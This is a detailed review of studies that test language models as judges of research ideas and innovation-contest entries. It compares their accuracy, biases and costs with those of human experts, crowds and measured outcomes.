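Changing the criteria helped some models and harmed others. On the human-only set, removing the warnings about trivial combinations raised GPT-5.4's macro-F1 by 10 points and lowered Opus 4.6's by nearly 7. The table shows how many mistakes of each kind the models made in several set-ups, which may explain the difference. These counts are calculated from the published F1 scores. The table also gives the cost of judging all 299 human ideas. The last two set-ups for each model are specialised novelty checkers that search the literature.

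| Model and set-up | Novel ideas rejected (of 154) | Other ideas passed (of 145) | Macro-F1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, standard | 26 | 32 | 81 | $13.67 |
| Opus 4.6, low reasoning effort | 49 | 29 | 74 | $2.43 |
| Opus 4.6, related papers supplied | 26 | 33 | 80 | $24.84 |
| Opus 4.6, Idea Novelty Checker | 11 | 105 | 56 | $30.11 |
| Opus 4.6, AI Scientist checker | 14 | 83 | 65 | $77.91 |
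| GPT-5.4, standard | 85 | 10 | 67 | $15.68 |
| GPT-5.4, low reasoning effort | 67 | 13 | 73 | $4.66 |
| GPT-5.4, related papers supplied | 67 | 13 | 73 | $19.36 |
| GPT-5.4, Idea Novelty Checker | 10 | 113 | 52 | $29.98 |
| GPT-5.4, AI Scientist checker | 126 | 9 | 48 | $27.41 |

With the standard prompt, GPT-5.4 was very strict, rejecting more than half of the ideas that reviewers had praised as original and passing hardly any of the others. Opus 4.6 wrongly rejected and wrongly passed ideas about equally often. Removing a warning from the prompt probably makes any model more lenient, which would help one that is too strict and harm one that is already balanced. If so, much of the apparent improvement or decline in judgement is only a change in strictness.

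The warnings helped more consistently when judges compared pairs from the mixed set. Removing them lowered all six judges' scores, by 5 to 13 points. Sternlicht and colleagues suggest this is because AI-generated ideas tend to be the kind of combination the warnings describe.

Reducing the reasoning effort also affected the two models differently. GPT-5.4 became less strict and more accurate. Opus 4.6's macro-F1 fell by only 7 points, but its false rejections rose from 26 to 49. Macro-F1 gives roughly equal weight to both kinds of mistake, so it can hide a rise in false rejections, which matters a great deal to someone who wants to avoid discarding good ideas. Even with the score of 88.9 on the mixed set, there were 30 false rejections among the 154 human papers.

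Repeating the calls made little difference to single scoring, where using one call instead of three lowered results by at most 5 points. Repetition mattered more for pairs, because fewer calls produced more ties. Sonnet 4.5 tied on 35 percent of the mixed pairs with six calls and 54 percent with two. Rewriting the ideas as short plans lowered some judges' single-scoring results by 6 to 8 points and left others almost unchanged.

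### Why literature search helps so little

Judging whether an idea is new requires knowing what already exists, so supplying related papers seems an obvious remedy. In *Beyond “Not Novel Enough”*, for example, Afzal, Nakov and colleagues (2026) model their system on expert reviewers. It extracts a paper's content, finds and summarises related work, and then compares the two.

Sternlicht and colleagues used a simpler version, in which a model identified up to three contributions in each idea and wrote five search queries about them. The judge then received the abstract of the best match for each query. For single scoring on the human-only set, adding these abstracts raised the scores of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 by about 6 points but made no significant difference to Opus 4.6, GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.2. The largest gain in any test was 16 points, for Opus 4.5 on mixed pairs.

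To find out what went wrong, the researchers read ten cases in which GPT-5.4 was right in all three calls without the papers and wrong in all three with them. In some, the papers made an original idea look ordinary. One idea combined two existing ways of measuring the distance between probability distributions. Without the papers, GPT-5.4 described both methods as familiar but credited the combination as original, as a human reviewer had done. Given one paper on each method, it called the idea a direct combination of the two.

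In other cases, the papers made a weak idea look original. Sonnet 4.5 had proposed a system that would learn to represent taste and smell from images, language, audio and molecular structure. GPT-5.4 at first dismissed this as a broad mixture of known components. Given the abstracts of five papers, none of which covered the whole proposal, it judged the idea novel. Five abstracts are a tiny sample of the literature, so an idea's absence from them is only weak evidence that it is new. The prompt may have encouraged the mistake by defining novelty relative to the supplied papers, much as the RQ-Bench prompts did for research questions.

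A more thorough search didn't solve the problem. The researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model, unlimited web searches for papers that predated the submissions. Its macro-F1 on the mixed set was 78, 11 points below Opus 4.6 with five supplied abstracts, and it cost ten times as much. The researchers did not report GPT-5.6 Sol's score without search, so searching may still have improved it.

The two specialised checkers did even worse on macro-F1. The cheapest ordinary prompt beat both by 8 to 29 points, with both models and on both sets. One of them, the Idea Novelty Checker, finds papers, ranks them by relevance and compares them with the idea, using expert-labelled examples. *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (Shahid, 2025) had reported that it agreed with experts about 13 percent more than existing approaches. Shahid also co-authored the new study, so there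 was no obvious motive to make the checker look bad. The other checker runs up to ten rounds of searches and comes from the AI Scientist, a system that tries to automate whole research projects.

The checkers made different kinds of mistakes, however. The Idea Novelty Checker rejected only 10 or 11 of the 154 novel ideas, fewer than any ordinary prompt in the table. But it also passed most of the unoriginal ideas, so it is a poor classifier but a fairly safe way to remove a small number of ideas. The AI Scientist checker rejected 14 novel ideas with Opus 4.6 and 126 with GPT-5.4, so anyone who changes the model inside such a system needs to retest it.

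Telling a model about the person whose judgement it should match doesn't reliably help either. Bao and colleagues got small gains from showing their judges the scientist's own hypotheses, but the gains were not significant for o4-mini Deep Research, the judge that could search the web. Its novelty judgements became less accurate when the papers it found and the scientist's hypotheses implied different views of what was new.

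### Were the generated ideas really less novel?

The accuracy figures for the mixed set depend on the assumption that Sonnet 4.5 never produced an idea as novel as the paper paired with it. Sternlicht and colleagues made this more likely to hold by choosing highly praised papers and a model no longer at the frontier. They also asked a computer science professor to judge 30 pairs without knowing which ideas came from people.

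They deliberately chose difficult pairs. They included all 21 pairs in the mixed set that Opus 4.6 had failed to get right with the standard prompt, four of its mistakes on ideas that GPT-5.4 had generated, and five pairs it had judged correctly. The professor spent about five hours on the task, chose the human paper in all 30 pairs, and considered none of the generated ideas novel. The professor called one of them, a proposal to model cause and effect between sound and images, a "generic shallow combination" of old techniques.

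This is good evidence that the labels are mostly right, but with only 30 pairs and one expert, some could still be wrong. If each label on the 25 difficult pairs had a one in ten chance of being wrong, an expert who always recognised the more novel idea would still have a 7 percent chance of agreeing with all 25. The professor may also have recognised AI writing, as the graduate students did with short stories, and marked it down.

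The assumption is weaker for newer generators. Most judges' scores fell when other models wrote the ideas, in several cases below chance for pairwise comparisons. A judge that chooses an idea by GPT-5.4 over a human paper may be making a mistake, or the label may be wrong because the idea is better.

Even if every label were correct, a judge could get a perfect score by rejecting anything an AI wrote, because the mixed set counts every generated idea as not novel. The set therefore can't show whether a judge would recognise an original idea from a model, which a laboratory would need if it used AI to generate hypotheses.

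### Rated examples and checklists

Showing a judge ideas that people have already rated has worked better than giving it papers. *Evaluating Creative Output With Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from Copenhagen Business School, compared GPT-4's evaluations of ideas with experts' and found moderate agreement only when the prompt contained both a basic evaluation framework and rated examples from across the range of quality. The article advises organisations to keep a database of ideas they have already evaluated, to draw examples from.

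Scored examples also brought GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini closer to people's ratings on creativity tests. Examples show a model how a particular group uses the rating scale, which a written definition can't fully convey. But they can make a model's scores for different qualities less distinct, as they did for the two smaller models, so an organisation that needs separate scores for novelty and usefulness should check that the two still differ.

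Another approach replaces the overall impression with a series of simple questions. In *Exploring the use of LLMs to evaluate design creativity*, Zhang, Han and Ahmed-Kristensen (2025) asked a judge whether a product's function already existed in another product and, if not, whether the new function applied to the whole product. The judge then answered the same two questions about the product's structure, and a table of rules converted the answers into a novelty score from 0 to 6. Four more questions covered usefulness, including whether the product would do its job and whether it was technically feasible.

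Ten models, including GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3.1, scored 78 ideas for holding hot drinks. People wrote about half of the ideas and ChatGPT wrote the rest. Two design experts, each with more than ten years of experience, had rated the same ideas and resolved their disagreements by discussion. Most of the models agreed with the experts more often when given a checklist than with a basic prompt. Gemma 2 already did well with the basic prompt, agreeing with the experts on more than 40 ideas.

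The checklist also brought the ten models' novelty scores closer together, reducing their average standard deviation per idea from 0.97 to 0.82. That could be because a fixed table leaves less room for scores to differ, and closer agreement doesn't make the answers correct. None of the models could search for existing products, so the answer to the first question depended on what each had learned in training.

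The measure of agreement was also generous. Zhang and colleagues grouped the seven possible scores into four bands (0, 1 to 2, 3 to 4, and 5 to 6) and counted a model and the experts as agreeing if their scores fell in the same band. They did not correct for chance. If both put most ideas in the middle bands, they would often agree without sharing any view of which ideas were better.

### Training on scientists' preferences

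Training changes the model itself, unlike prompts and examples. Bao and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, to predict which of two hypotheses a scientist would rate higher. The result is a *reward model*, which gives an idea a numerical score instead of writing a reply.

The researchers first turned the ratings into pairs. Each scientist had rated up to five hypotheses, and the researchers paired only neighbouring ones, the first with the second, the second with the third, and so on. They dropped ties and any pair whose order could be inferred from other pairs. If a scientist prefers A to B and B to C, for example, the preference for A over C adds no information. When they included such inferable pairs, the model got nearly 90 percent of the training pairs right but fewer than 60 percent of the test pairs, which suggests that it was memorising.

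The training uses the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference between two scores into a probability. If the model gives ideas A and B scores of *r*(A) and *r*(B), then

probability that the scientist prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

Equal scores give A a 50 percent chance of being preferred, and a lead of 1 gives it a 73 percent chance. Apart from its scale, this is the Elo formula that Ideation Arena used. Training adjusts the model to make the scientists' actual preferences as probable as possible.

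On its own, this formula treats a narrow preference and an overwhelming one alike. Bao and colleagues therefore added a margin based on the gap between the scientist's ratings. For each pair, training tries to reduce the loss

loss = −ln( 1 / (1 + e^(−(*d* − *λm*))) )

where *d* is the model's score for the preferred idea minus its score for the other, *m* is the gap between the two human ratings, and *λ* sets how much the gap counts. Suppose that *d* is 1 and *λ* is 1. If the scientist rated the ideas 6 and 5, *m* is 1 and the loss is 0.69. If the ratings were 8 and 5, *m* is 3 and the loss is 2.13, so training pushes harder to separate the two scores. The model produces separate scores for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and the three losses are added together.

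The researchers trained one evaluator for each field and a general one on all four fields. Finally, they tested the evaluators on ratings not used in training. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each evaluator gave the higher score to the idea the scientist preferred.

| Field | Field's own evaluator (novelty / feasibility / probability) | General evaluator (novelty / feasibility / probability) |
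|---|---|---|
| Biology | 69 / 62 / 67 | 63 / 57 / 64 |
| Social science | 64 / 62 / 67 | 63 / 62 / 64 |
| Medicine | 67 / 60 / 66 | 62 / 66 / 68 |
| Chemistry | 60 / 48 / 62 | 63 / 59 / 68 |

Specialised training helped most in biology, which supplied 68 percent of the papers. Chemistry supplied 3 percent, and the chemistry evaluator did worse than the general one on every quality. If the test pairs were divided in the same proportions, about 150 of the 5,000 came from chemistry. The standard error would be about four points, so the 48 percent for feasibility would be indistinguishable from guessing.

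How much training helped depends on the baseline. Existing reward models, which learned from general human preferences, scored between 47 and 55 percent. But o4-mini Deep Research, with no special training, reached 61, 59 and 61 percent when it compared two ideas directly. The general evaluator's results, weighted by each field's share of the papers, are only slightly better, at about 63, 59 and 65 percent. Its clearer advantage is stability, because it scores each idea separately and its results can't change when the order of two ideas is swapped, as the prompted judges' results often did.

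Training an evaluator on one of the three qualities also didn't teach it to predict the others. An evaluator trained only on novelty ratings correctly predicted biologists' feasibility preferences 45 percent of the time, slightly worse than guessing, so the biologists evidently didn't treat novelty and feasibility as the same thing.

### Is 61 percent the right human benchmark?

Bao and colleagues compare these results with the 61.0 percent agreement they found between conference reviewers. The biology evaluator exceeds that figure on all three qualities, and they conclude that their evaluators now match the consistency of human peer reviewers. However, the 61 percent comes from different people doing a different task.

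The conference reviewers, many of them computer scientists, scored finished papers, which seem easier to agree on than ideas alone. Two biologists might therefore agree on fewer than 61 percent of the hypothesis pairs, in which case the evaluator would be further ahead than it appears.

Another difference has the opposite effect, lowering agreement in the conference data for reasons unrelated to the papers. In the evaluators' test, the same scientist had rated both ideas in a pair, so whether that scientist was generous or harsh didn't affect which idea scored higher. The scores for two conference papers usually came from different reviewers, so a mediocre paper with a generous reviewer could outscore a better paper with a harsh one. Bao and colleagues acknowledge this and describe 61 percent as a minimum that a reliable model should exceed.

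The two differences may not cancel out, and the data don't show which is larger. For a proper benchmark, a second scientist from the same specialty would rate the same five hypotheses. The researchers could then compare how often the evaluator and the second scientist each agreed with the first scientist's preferences.

### Learning the raters' tastes

An evaluator that learns to predict scientists' ratings also learns the scientists' preference for ideas that resembled their own. Bao and colleagues included each scientist's own hypotheses in the evaluator's prompt to represent that person's perspective, so the evaluator could have improved its predictions just by learning to compare each new idea with those hypotheses.

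A simple test would be to rank the ideas only by their similarity to the author's hypothesis and see how often that ranking matched the ratings. The researchers tried a similar test for novelty, using each idea's distance from the research puzzle, and it performed near chance. They did not report a test using the author's hypothesis, even though the known preference is for ideas similar to it.

A laboratory that wants to screen new hypotheses also has to decide whose existing ideas to put in the prompt. If it uses the laboratory director's, the evaluator may favour hypotheses that the director would have thought of anyway. Similarly, a model trained on a contest's past decisions could learn the habits of that contest's judges.

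Bao and colleagues also point out that a field's sense of what is novel or plausible shifts as its members argue and make discoveries, while a trained evaluator preserves the views of the people who supplied its ratings. Those ratings all concern ideas from 26 models, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, so the evaluator's accuracy on hypotheses from people or newer models is unknown. Testing it on more ratings from the same scientists would not reveal a bias they share, because the new ratings would contain it too.

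## Whose judgement better predicts how ideas turn out?

A model judge that reproduces scientists' ratings, including their preference for ideas like their own, is only as useful as those ratings. To test the ratings, researchers need a standard to compare them with. *Expert opinion* is what specialists think of an idea before anyone tries it. *Measured results* are what happens when someone tries it. *Later recognition* is what the finished work earns, such as citations in other researchers' papers. These standards can conflict, since experts may dismiss an idea that would work, and a method that works may attract few citations.

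Most of the comparisons so far used expert opinion as the standard, and a contest client's choice of winner is usually an expert opinion too. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) collected such opinions with unusual care. Experienced AI safety researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers felt strongly confident, and estimate that human researchers would agree with 77 percent of the resulting labels. Claude Fable 5 agreed with 60 percent. Fable 5 is far newer than most of the models in earlier tests, so the gap between models and specialists has not simply closed with time. The labels are still opinions, though, and discussion can raise agreement by spreading one person's mistake as well as by correcting it.

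### Carrying out the ideas

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had other researchers carry out the ideas from their earlier comparison of people and AI in natural language processing. Forty-three researchers completed one project each, 19 based on human ideas and 24 on ideas from a system that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each participant chose preferred topics and received a random idea on one of them, so nobody could pick the ideas that looked most promising. Participants could change details such as the datasets but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours on the work and wrote a short paper about it.

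Fifty-eight reviewers, who had published a median of 11 papers, then judged the papers and code without knowing whether a person or a model had supplied the idea. The table compares their average scores, out of 10, with the scores reviewers had given the same ideas before anyone tried them.

| Quality | Human ideas (before / after) | AI ideas (before / after) |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 / 4.90 | 5.78 / 4.73 |
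| Excitement | 4.40 / 4.48 | 5.65 / 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 / 4.78 | 6.00 / 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 / 3.97 | 5.38 / 3.41 |

The AI ideas started well ahead of the human ideas on every quality but finished behind on all of them. Their scores fell significantly further than those of the human ideas, but the human ideas' final lead could be due to chance because there were only 43 projects.

Reviewers of the untested ideas had often assumed that the method would work, whereas those who reviewed the finished projects could see whether it had. They also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements that the earlier reviewers had overlooked. Some changes made during the projects may have hurt the AI ideas. For six of them, participants used an automatic evaluation instead of the planned study with human raters, to save time and money. When Si and colleagues left those six out,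 the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly further than the human ideas' scores.

The later scores are also opinions, but they are grounded in evidence. The "effectiveness" score is the closest to a measured result, because reviewers based it on whether the method had outperformed existing ones.

In this study, scores given before the ideas were tested did little to identify the ones that did best afterwards. The correlation between effectiveness scores before and after testing was 0.17 for the AI ideas and 0.02 for the human ones. For excitement about the AI ideas, it was −0.32. These figures are imprecise, and the two effectiveness results together are compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.2 and 0.4. The early scores were also noisy, since reviewers of the untested ideas barely agreed with one another, and noise would weaken the correlation even if the reviewers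 had some insight.

The study also indirectly tests a model judge, because a model had already screened the AI ideas. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the system generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a Swiss tournament, which pairs ideas that have won similar numbers of comparisons. The ideas that disappointed were therefore ideas the model had ranked highly. The ranking may still have been useful, because the ideas at the bottom might have done even worse.

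### Predicting which method will win

Researchers can measure results more directly when two methods are run on the same tests. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of methods that AI papers had compared on at least three benchmarks, and counted the method that did better on more of them as the winner. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it summaries of related papers from before June 2024. At least one method in each of the 1,585 test pairs was newer than that.

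The fine-tuned model picked the winner in 77 percent of the test pairs. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 did so in 52 percent, and reasoning models such as o3 did about the same. Wen and colleagues asked about each pair twice, with the order swapped, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. A model that guessed at random each time would be right both times in only 25 percent of cases, so 52 percent could reflect some skill, although Wen and colleagues describe it as no better than guessing.

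Related papers helped only when the system used their full text. On a sample of 600 pairs, adding abstracts lowered untrained GPT-4.1's accuracy from 42 to 39 percent, while adding summaries of whole papers raised it to 53 percent. Abstracts rarely include the detailed comparisons that show which parts of a method work. This may also be partly why they helped the novelty judges so little.

Twenty-five researchers, five for each of five topics, made predictions for 45 of the pairs, which Wen and colleagues describe as a challenging subset. About two-thirds had published on their assigned topic, and the others had read widely about it. The researchers' majority vote was right on 22 pairs (49 percent), and the fine-tuned model was right on 29 (64 percent). This gap suggests that the model predicts better, but by a rough calculation, two equally good judges would differ by at least seven pairs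 about one time in eight.

The stronger finding is that the researchers showed no sign of skill on these pairs. Their individual answers matched the majority vote 75 percent of the time, but five people flipping coins would match their own majority 69 percent of the time, because each person's answer is part of the vote. The best researcher on each topic averaged 60 percent accuracy, while the best of five coin-flippers would average about 69 percent on nine pairs, the typical number per topic.

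Papers mostly present methods that worked, so a model might learn to spot the method a paper was written to promote. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy did not depend on whether the newer method had won, and that adding famous laboratories' names to the losing ideas did not mislead the model. They also tested it on 35 unpublished projects that researchers had carried out for a study of AI-generated ideas. Its accuracy was 64 percent, compared with 77 percent on published work, though the sample was small.

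*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) takes its outcomes from public leaderboards instead. Small fine-tuned models again matched or beat frontier models. The paper proposes using the small models to shortlist ideas but does not measure how well that works.

### Knowing which predictions to trust

Experiments in the natural sciences seem harder to predict. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about physics, chemistry and biology experiments published after March 2025. Some questions were multiple choice, while others required a number or a written explanation. Fifteen models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, answered between 14 and 26 percent correctly. A separately recruited group of experts in these fields got about 20 percent.

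The experts were much better than the models at recognising which of their answers were reliable. Experts and models both rated how predictable each outcome was without running the experiment. Experts were right about 5 percent of the time on the outcomes they considered least predictable and about 80 percent of the time on those they considered most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed at about 20 percent whatever rating they gave.

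For screening, this difference could matter more than the averages. Suppose all the experts' answers fell into the two extreme groups, one right 80 percent of the time and the other 5 percent. To average 20 percent, a fifth of the answers would have to be in the reliable group (0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 5 = 20). A laboratory could act on those answers and run only the remaining experiments. With a model that is right a fifth of the time on every kind of question, the laboratory can't tell which experiments to skip. These models are about a year old, however, and newer ones may be better at recognising reliable answers.

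### Learning from results along the way

Current models do well when they can see results and adjust. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested models and 24 human experts on eight AI research problems, such as choosing data to train a language model. The model or expert proposed an experiment, a separate coding agent ran it, and the results informed the next proposal. The experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, NVIDIA and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the standard for comparison.

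Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much computing time each participant needed to reach the same score. A model that needs 10 hours where an expert needs 20 has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). This is the clearest evidence that a current model can outperform specialists at some part of research judgement.

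However, the task is quite different from screening. The problems came with fast, reliable scoring, so a participant who made a poor choice could see the result and try something else. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method and validation scores on four problems, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four problems are too few to establish the size of that effect, and the experts in the comparison had kept their scores.

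In a separate test, models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments after seeing the earlier experiments and scores from the same run. The error measure divides each miss by the run's usual change from one score to the next. Always predicting the previous score gave an error of 0.61, and random variation between runs made an error below about 0.21 impossible. Models closed half the gap between those two figures, which implies an error of about 0.41, or a miss of about 0.8 points if scores typically moved by two points between experiments. No people made the same predictions, so the test doesn't show whether people or models predict better.

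Language models can predict how ideas will turn out more accurately when they are given records of earlier experiments. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), these records raised the rank correlation between predicted and measured improvements by an average of 0.27 across five research settings. The models also learned more from the records than two standard statistical methods did. A laboratory that uses a model to judge ideas may therefore get more from giving it records of past experiments than records of which ideas its staff liked.

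### Predicting citations

Many ideas have no benchmark to settle the matter, so some researchers predict citations instead. SciJudge, the model that Kargupta and colleagues used to assess likely impact, comes from *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026). It compares two papers and predicts which will receive more citations. The underlying definition of a paper's impact adds up the citations it can expect each year:

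impact = E[*c*₁] + E[*c*₂] + E[*c*₃] + …

Here *c*₁ is the number of new citations in the first year, and E is the expected value. SciJudge only chooses between two papers. *FAME* (2026), which also forecasts academic impact, ranks a collection by having SciJudge compare every pair of papers and counting each paper's wins.

Training also seems to improve citation prediction. In *SciImpact* (2026), Qwen3-4B, a small open model, matched or beat larger commercial models at predicting scientific impact after fine-tuning.

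Citations measure attention, which depends on more than quality. A paper on a popular topic has more potential readers than an equally good paper in a small field. A flawed paper can be cited by people correcting it, and a negative result that saves others months of work may get few citations. In a published example, SciJudge based a correct prediction partly on how general a paper's topic was. That is sensible for predicting citations, but a laboratory that screened ideas this way would tend to discard specialised work.

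Different measures of recognition don't necessarily agree either. *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026) tried to predict the standing of a paper's journal from six other measures, including the paper's citation record, which together explained only 17 percent of the variation.

Predicted citations are even weaker evidence. Kargupta and colleagues report that training their idea generator raised the predicted impact of its proposals by up to 32 percentage points. The proposals have no citation record yet, so the gain shows only that the judge rated them higher.

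### Forecasting events

Models have a better record on questions that events will settle. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a contest on Metaculus, a forecasting platform, between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI bots. Questions in such contests include how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, compared with 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The latest gap has a p-value of 0.935, meaning that two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 94 percent of the time.

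The result is a statistical tie between teams, but professionals took the top four individual places. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so adding weak models to a panel can make it worse. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion about people with exceptional forecasting records, although the human forecasts date from 2024.

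Some of this skill should carry over to untested ideas. Good forecasters check how often similar attempts have succeeded and avoid overconfidence, and both habits would help a screener. But car deliveries have a long series of past figures, whereas a novel idea has few close precedents. An idea's result also depends on who carries it out and how well. And the number of cars delivered becomes known whatever anyone predicted, but when a screener predicts that an idea will fail, usually nobody finds out whether it would have.

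### The ideas nobody tried

Suppose a model judge passes 30 of a laboratory's 100 ideas, and 12 of those 30 work. If 20 of the 100 ideas were good, the judge picked twice as many good ones as random selection would have. But if 40 were good, random selection would also have picked 12, and the judge rejected 28 good ideas. The laboratory's records look the same in both cases because it never tried the other 70 ideas. If it tried ten of them, chosen at random, it could expect about one success in the first case and four in the second.

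Missing outcomes can also make a good judge look poor. Suppose ratings and results follow bell curves and would correlate at 0.50 if a laboratory tried every idea. If it tries only the top fifth by rating, the correlation among those ideas drops to about 0.26 because their ratings vary less. A judge whose ratings correlate only weakly with results in a funder's records may therefore still be useful.

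Accepting an idea can also affect how it turns out. An approved project gets money, equipment and staff, and some mediocre ideas succeed because capable people spend years on them. If a rejected idea fails without that support, that doesn't show the judge was right.

The data for training outcome predictors have the same gap, because Wen and colleagues' pairs, the public leaderboards and SciJudge's citations all come from work that somebody considered worth doing and reporting. Random assignment, as in the execution study, prevents researchers from choosing only the ideas they expect to succeed, but it takes a lot of work. The study's 43 projects took about 4,400 hours and still left out the ideas that the model had ranked lowest.

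## What has happened when models screened real contest entries?

Most organisations can't try out every idea they collect, so they rely on people's opinions to choose. Many do this through an innovation contest, in which a company or charity describes a problem and invites the public to propose solutions. Reviewers quickly read all the entries and discard the weakest, then a jury or the client paying for the contest studies the rest and picks the winners. MIT Solve, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that funds social ventures, received more than 2,200 entries in 2024. Its staff usually discard about half in the first round. Outside judges choose finalists from the rest, and the finalists pitch to a panel of specialists.

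A model could save the most work in the first round, which has the most entries. It would only need to identify the entries that have no chance of winning. But mistakes at this stage are hard to correct, because the jury never sees the discarded entries.

### A program that removed weak ideas

*Can AI Help in Ideation?* (Bell, Pescher and colleagues, 2024) tested a much simpler forerunner of today's model judges on 4,191 ideas from 21 contests. Even the best earlier models based on theories of creativity could not pick the ideas that experts liked most. But a simple regression that kept only the most useful predictors could remove many of the ideas that experts thought were bad.

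One of the most useful predictors was *word atypicality*, which measures how much an idea's wording differs from the wording common in its contest. Ideas with unusual wording were often vague or off-topic, according to *Smarter Idea Selection* (2026). But a very original idea may also need unusual words, so the researchers advise removing fewer ideas in new fields.

An *idea screening efficiency curve* summarises the program's performance. The horizontal axis shows the share of all ideas that the program removes, and the vertical axis shows the share of good ideas lost, with "good" meaning shortlisted in the contest. Removing ideas at random would produce a diagonal line, because discarding 44 percent of all ideas would lose about 44 percent of the good ones. The best version of the program discarded 44 percent and lost only 14 percent of the good ones. Managers typically accept losing 15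 percent of good ideas to remove a quarter of the entries, or 30 percent to remove half. On that scale, they would accept losing about 26 percent to remove 44 percent of the entries, compared with the program's loss of 14 percent.

A contest organiser can choose any point on the curve, depending on how bad it would be to miss a good idea. A two-step version, for organisers who are unwilling to lose a winner, removed 21 percent of the ideas and kept every first-place winner. If each contest had one such winner, removing the same share at random would have had less than a 1 percent chance of keeping all 21. But 21 winners are too few to show that the method never loses one, because a method that loses 13 percent of winners would still have about a 5 percent chance of keeping them all.

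The researchers then held another contest, which they had not used to build the program, and had experts inside and outside the company evaluate the ideas. The program predicted the internal experts' choices better than the external experts did. It had therefore learned something about what such companies shortlist, but it was not necessarily a better judge of ideas than the external experts, who may have had good reasons to disagree with the internal ones.

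### Matching the client's choices

In *Large Language Models Augment or Substitute Human Experts in Idea Screening*, a working paper from the business school HEC Paris, Yang, Borah and colleagues (2025) added a language model to this kind of system. They used 74,436 ideas from 153 contests that a crowdsourcing platform ran for major advertisers. The platform's internal experts had rated the ideas to pick a small set for further review. The researchers combined the language model's output with a machine learning model trained on past expert ratings and clients' final choices.

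The combined system reduced the work of evaluation by 28.4 percent, but very little of that came from the language model. The paper attributes "3.8%" to the model, which could mean either 3.8 percentage points, about an eighth of the reduction, or 3.8 percent of the reduction, about one percentage point. The rest came from reweighting the experts' scores so that the combined score better matched what clients wanted.

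The language model mattered more for the number of experts needed. The platform could have done without 3 of 10 experts with machine learning alone, and without 5 with the language model. The experts whose ratings the language model could reproduce best were not necessarily the worst at their job, because even a skilled expert can add little to a panel if someone else already supplies the same judgement.

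An earlier study by some of the same researchers, Kireyev, Timoshenko and Yang (2020), in *Scaling Human Effort in Idea Screening and Content Evaluation*, had found that two evaluators could match clients' choices equally well and still contribute very different amounts of new information. Suppose that two experts' scores each correlate at *r* with the client's preferences and at *s* with each other. If the scores are equally spread out, their average correlates with the client's preferences at

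*r* × √( 2 / (1 + *s*) )

If *r* is 0.40, the average reaches only 0.41 when the experts nearly duplicate each other (*s* = 0.90), but 0.52 when *s* is 0.20. A model judge that closely imitates an expert can therefore replace that expert, but adding it to a panel that already includes the expert would help little.

### Juries, crowds and GPT-3.5

The advertising contests covered subjects most people know something about. In *Idea Evaluation for Solutions to Specialized Problems*, Gimpel, Laubacher and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model or a crowd could replace a jury on more technical topics. They took 104 proposals, 26 from each of four climate change contests on the MIT Climate CoLab platform. The original juries usually had two to five policymakers, scientists, investors or business representatives. The least specialised contest was about changing attitudes and behaviour, and the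 most specialised was about energy supply.

The crowd was 143 novices recruited online, who each rated six proposals. The model judge was GPT-3.5, now several generations old, which scored each proposal 30 times. Both used the juries' four-point scale for whether a proposal should advance.

Gimpel and colleagues turned the average scores into decisions using both a pass mark and a ranking. The pass mark advanced every proposal that averaged at least 2.5. The ranking advanced the highest-scoring proposals, as many as the jury had advanced. The table shows *balanced accuracy*, which averages the share of the jury's accepted proposals that the judge accepted and the share of its rejected proposals that the judge rejected, so a judge that accepts everything gets 50 percent.

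| Contest | Crowd, pass mark | GPT-3.5, pass mark | Crowd, ranking | GPT-3.5, ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitudes and behaviour | 79 | 50 | 77 | 80 |
| Adaptation to climate change | 56 | 50 | 66 | 74 |
| Land use | 50 | 50 | 54 | 69 |
| Energy supply | 50 | 50 | 69 | 76 |

With a pass mark, GPT-3.5 passed all 104 proposals because its average scores clustered around 3.5. Ranking the proposals by the same scores gave much better results. The crowd of novices did well with a pass mark on the least specialised topic but passed every proposal in the two most specialised contests. Ranking made the differences between topics smaller and statistically insignificant, so the novices' difficulty with technical topics was partly a reluctance to reject proposals they didn't understand.

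The published percentages imply that the juries advanced 47 of the 104 proposals. Using the ranking, GPT-3.5 would have discarded 56 proposals, including 12 of those 47, or about a quarter. The crowd would have discarded 17 of the 47, or 36 percent. Extended to this many discarded entries, the managers' rule of thumb would allow a loss of about a third, so GPT-3.5 would have met it and the crowd would have narrowly missed it. With only 26 proposals per contest, GPT-3.5's lead over the crowd was not statistically significant.

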